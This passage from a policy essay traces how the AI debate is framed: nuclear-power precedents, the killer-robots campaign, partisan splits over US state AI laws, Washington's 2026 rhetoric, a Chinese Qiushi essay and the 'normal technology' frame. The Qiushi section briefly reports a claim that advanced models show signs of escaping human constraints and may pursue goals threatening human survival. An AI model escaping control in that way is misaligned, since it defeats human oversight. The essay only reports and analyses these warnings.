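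William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989) studied the same change in more detail, using television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In the early decades, a "progress" frame had almost no competition. When part of the Fermi reactor near Detroit melted in 1966, the national press paid little attention. Three Mile Island was a worse accident, but by then journalists also had other frames. In the "runaway" frame, people had built something they couldn't control. In the "public accountability" frame, companies put profit ahead of safety, and officials let them. AI safety and AI ethics researchers later used similar frames.

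Supporters of nuclear power also found new frames. After the oil embargo of 1973, they argued that nuclear power would free America from foreign suppliers. President George W. Bush's administration returned to this argument in 2001, during an energy crisis in California, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. The attacks of 11 September that year made the argument less persuasive, because experts and journalists began to discuss nuclear plants as targets for terrorists.

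The race with China could do for AI what energy independence did for nuclear power. People who no longer believe that AI will improve their lives may still support its rapid development if they fear that China will otherwise control it. The race frame also isn't tied to a single institution comparable to the Joint Committee, since the Commerce Department, the Pentagon, the White House and several congressional committees all use it. This makes it easier for critics to find a friendly venue, such as a state legislature, but winning over one venue does less damage to the frame.

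### Why killer robots stayed a separate issue

Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013 to seek a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Thirteen months later, governments were discussing these weapons in Geneva under an existing treaty on conventional weapons. That was very quick for disarmament diplomacy. By 2015, the killer robots frame was nearly as common in the news as the competition frame, but it then fell far behind.

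The campaign kept autonomous weapons on the international agenda. Governments in Geneva endorsed non-binding principles in 2019, and in December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the weapons by 152 votes to 4. But by the end of 2025 there was still no treaty, and debates about AI in general had moved on to other subjects.

The choice of venue is part of the reason. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few governments that want to keep their options open can block a treaty. Campaigners against landmines faced the same obstacle in the 1990s and got their treaty by negotiating outside that forum with willing countries. But a ban on autonomous weapons would be less useful without the countries most likely to build them.

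The frame was also too narrow to attract many allies. Someone campaigning against biased hiring software gains little by talking about killer robots. Some laws also treat military AI separately. The EU's AI Act, for instance, doesn't apply to AI used only for military purposes. In the example of advocacy groups arriving in a capital, few newcomers would have found this frame worth adopting, however early it appeared.

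Officials could also answer the campaign easily. Since 2012, Pentagon policy had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so a spokesperson could say that the United States had no plans to build killer robots. Officials could also argue that Russia and China would ignore a ban, which was one reason the National Security Commission on AI gave for opposing it. The threat frame was competing with the race frame on military AI, where the race frame was strongest.

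The campaigners' remedy has lasted better than their name for the problem. In November 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions, which is close to the campaign's central demand. But generals have their own reasons to want control of their weapons, so the campaign may have had little influence on this position.

### How a bipartisan issue becomes partisan

An early frame can also give way when a subject becomes attached to an older political fight. Jacobson and colleagues studied this in American states between 2019 and 2022, when legislators in both parties often voted for the same AI laws.

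Researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received survey answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. Of the respondents, 65 percent thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address.

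The agreement weakened when the questions became more specific. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 percent. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on self-driving vehicles.

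Only about 2 percent of the legislators replied, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. About 43 respondents were Democrats, so smaller differences, such as the 12-point gap on automating jobs, could easily be due to chance. The survey ran only once, before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the parties moved apart.

The case studies are better evidence of how partisan divisions begin. They cover four laws, one of which Illinois amended after two years.

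| Law | Problem that supporters stressed | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Secrecy | Public access to information about the software | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI that reviews job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment on hiring | Racial bias | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
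| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Testing and reporting by insurers | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several social and ethical risks | A pause on some purchases | Some Republicans in favour |

In Idaho, supporters of the bill first argued that the software could be racially biased. Some opponents denied this, and a defence lawyer said the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. The Republican sponsor then focused on secrecy, telling colleagues that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". Legislators removed the requirement that the software be free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

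The head of a trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill. His industry earns money when defendants have to pay to leave jail, so software that helped judges release people without bail threatened its business. The frame that both parties accepted therefore also suited the bail industry.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan split:

- how people define the problem
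- which policy tool they propose
- who takes part in the debate
- which established policy area the issue becomes part of.

Some researchers use "subsystem shopping" to describe attempts to choose the policy area in which an issue is debated. Venue shoppers look for a sympathetic institution, whereas subsystem shoppers try to attach an issue to a subject area where they expect support. Colorado's facial recognition bill, for example, covered schools as well as the police, which made it harder to treat as just another crime issue. Six academics supported the bill at the hearings, and only two witnesses opposed it. A year earlier, insurance companies had faced civil rights and consumer groups over a bill on insurance pricing, and no academics had testified.

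The Colorado votes became less partisan from one year to the next, so agreement doesn't always break down with time. The subject and the participants seem to have mattered more than the date. All four cases are laws that passed, so the study would have missed any bills that partisan arguments killed.

Early agreement can also hide disagreement. Some Republicans may have accepted weak disclosure rules because they expected them to prevent stronger ones, while some Democrats may have seen the same rules as a first step. Both groups could use the word "transparency" as long as nobody asked what should come next. Once a party is known for a particular position on AI, its members risk angering their allies if they change it. That risk could keep a frame in place even if the frame arrived fairly late.

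### Did Washington's frame change in autumn 2026?

Politicians have changed frames if they describe a different problem and want a different remedy, usually from a different institution. If they add a new danger to the problem but keep the old remedy, they have fitted that danger into the old frame.

In the second week of September 2026, AI company staff, American lawmakers and the EU called for limits on AI, while Trump said he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day, reporters in Ireland asked Trump about it. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) quotes him as blaming "negative forces" for such warnings. He also suggested that beating China would help to deal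 with AI's risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

That last argument turns a reason to slow down into a reason to speed up. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that if American leadership is a matter of national security, the administration can describe a slowdown as the real danger. Amodei had also wanted America to stay ahead, but so that it could use part of its lead for safety work. Trump made no specific proposal for doing that.

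On 14 September, Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reported his view that a president with a high IQ was the only guardrail AI needed. On 4 October, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that by early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

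The change was smaller than the headlines suggest. Trump had already said in Ireland that "we can put guardrails" on AI and accepted that some regulation was necessary. In both September and November, he made any restrictions depend on staying ahead of China, which placed the safety concern within the race frame.

The task force could matter more than the speeches if it gets permanent staff. Setting it up suggests the administration took some danger seriously. But intelligence agencies mainly study foreign threats, so a task force under their director is more likely to look for dangers in China than in American laboratories. A regulator with the power to stop a model's release would have been better evidence of a new frame.

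People who warn about AI can also use the race frame to gain support. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) says that Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously, but should not be used as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. A warning about AI strengthens the race frame if politicians respond by giving American companies more protection from Chinese competitors.

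Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much clearer break when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and put a new Department of Artificial Intelligence in charge. It treats the technology itself as the problem and stopping it as the remedy. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

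The frame changed here, but only among the bill's supporters, and the bill hasn't become law. It also has several features that Jacobson and colleagues would expect to divide the parties. A ban is the strongest kind of regulation, and in their survey, support for expanding the government's AI expertise was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

In February 2026, *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argued that the American left mostly refused to take AI seriously and was leaving the debate to the right. Seven months later, two prominent politicians on the left were proposing the most drastic AI law in Congress. If Democrats adopt their position, the existential threat frame will gain a powerful sponsor, but Republicans may find it harder to support. A partisan split isn't inevitable, since senators from both parties voted together in 2025 to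 remove the ban on state AI laws.

### A warning in *Qiushi*

China's leaders also began to hear more about existential risk that autumn. In September, China rejected American warnings about extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published its own warning in an essay.

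*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026) says that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The journal Qiushi repeated the passage on its website on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?") (Qiushi, 2026).

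*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It also cautions that some readers may read the language as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

The warning is one sentence in a long list of problems that also includes faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan gives more space to inequality between countries, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan also attacks unnamed countries for imposing export controls and treating AI too broadly as a security matter.

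Chinese officials had been recommending the essay's remedies for some time. Qing Yuan wants a larger role for the United Nations, more computing power and training for developing countries, and room for companies to experiment, and doesn't call for anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan also argues that governments should keep AI under human control, but begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

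The older Chinese frame, in which AI is a tool for development that all countries should govern together, came to include the new danger. A threat to human survival became one more reason to oppose American export controls and support international organisations. The change may still matter because officials who want stricter testing can now quote a Party journal. It was also less sudden than the contrast with September suggests. Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the risks of losing control of AI, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that month.

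### An attempt at a different frame

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) tried to change the terms of the debate. They charted the debate's participants by whether they take seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulations, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

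Many heads of AI companies say yes to the first question and pay little attention to the second. Kapoor and colleagues say some of the industry's strongest critics do the same, concentrating on slowing AI down because they also expect superintelligence to sweep everything else aside. People on the opposite side treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to say yes to both questions.

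Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. An enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that new drugs will still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the bottleneck, but think the sceptic should also ask how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. On AI's dangers, they want governments to put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, rather than rely only on making the models safe.

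This frame differs from both the race and the existential threat in that the problem is slow institutional adaptation. The remedy is to reform institutions, which would involve hospitals, courts and drug regulators as well as AI companies. The frame depends on human organisations slowing AI down, which they may do much less than Kapoor and colleagues expect if AI soon becomes able to run companies and laboratories by itself. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test for this ability by giving AI agents long, open-ended research tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents had written.

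Narayanan and Kapoor's framing has changed as AI has advanced. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, presented their view as an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence. They said even then that a "normal" technology could transform society, as electricity had. But their 2026 essay puts transformation first, and the possibility that AI will automate AI research is now one of its main subjects. Their core claim about slow institutions is the same, but their frame now includes a concern from the one it was meant to challenge.

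This frame may be hard to turn into a campaign. "Beat China" and "ban superintelligence" give a legislator something specific to vote for, whereas reforming institutions means something different for each institution. The frame also has no obvious opponent to blame. Before nuclear power's progress frame collapsed, a court ruling and several congressional committees had supported its critics. Kapoor and colleagues have started a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which could give their frame the permanent staff that earlier critics of the race frame lacked.
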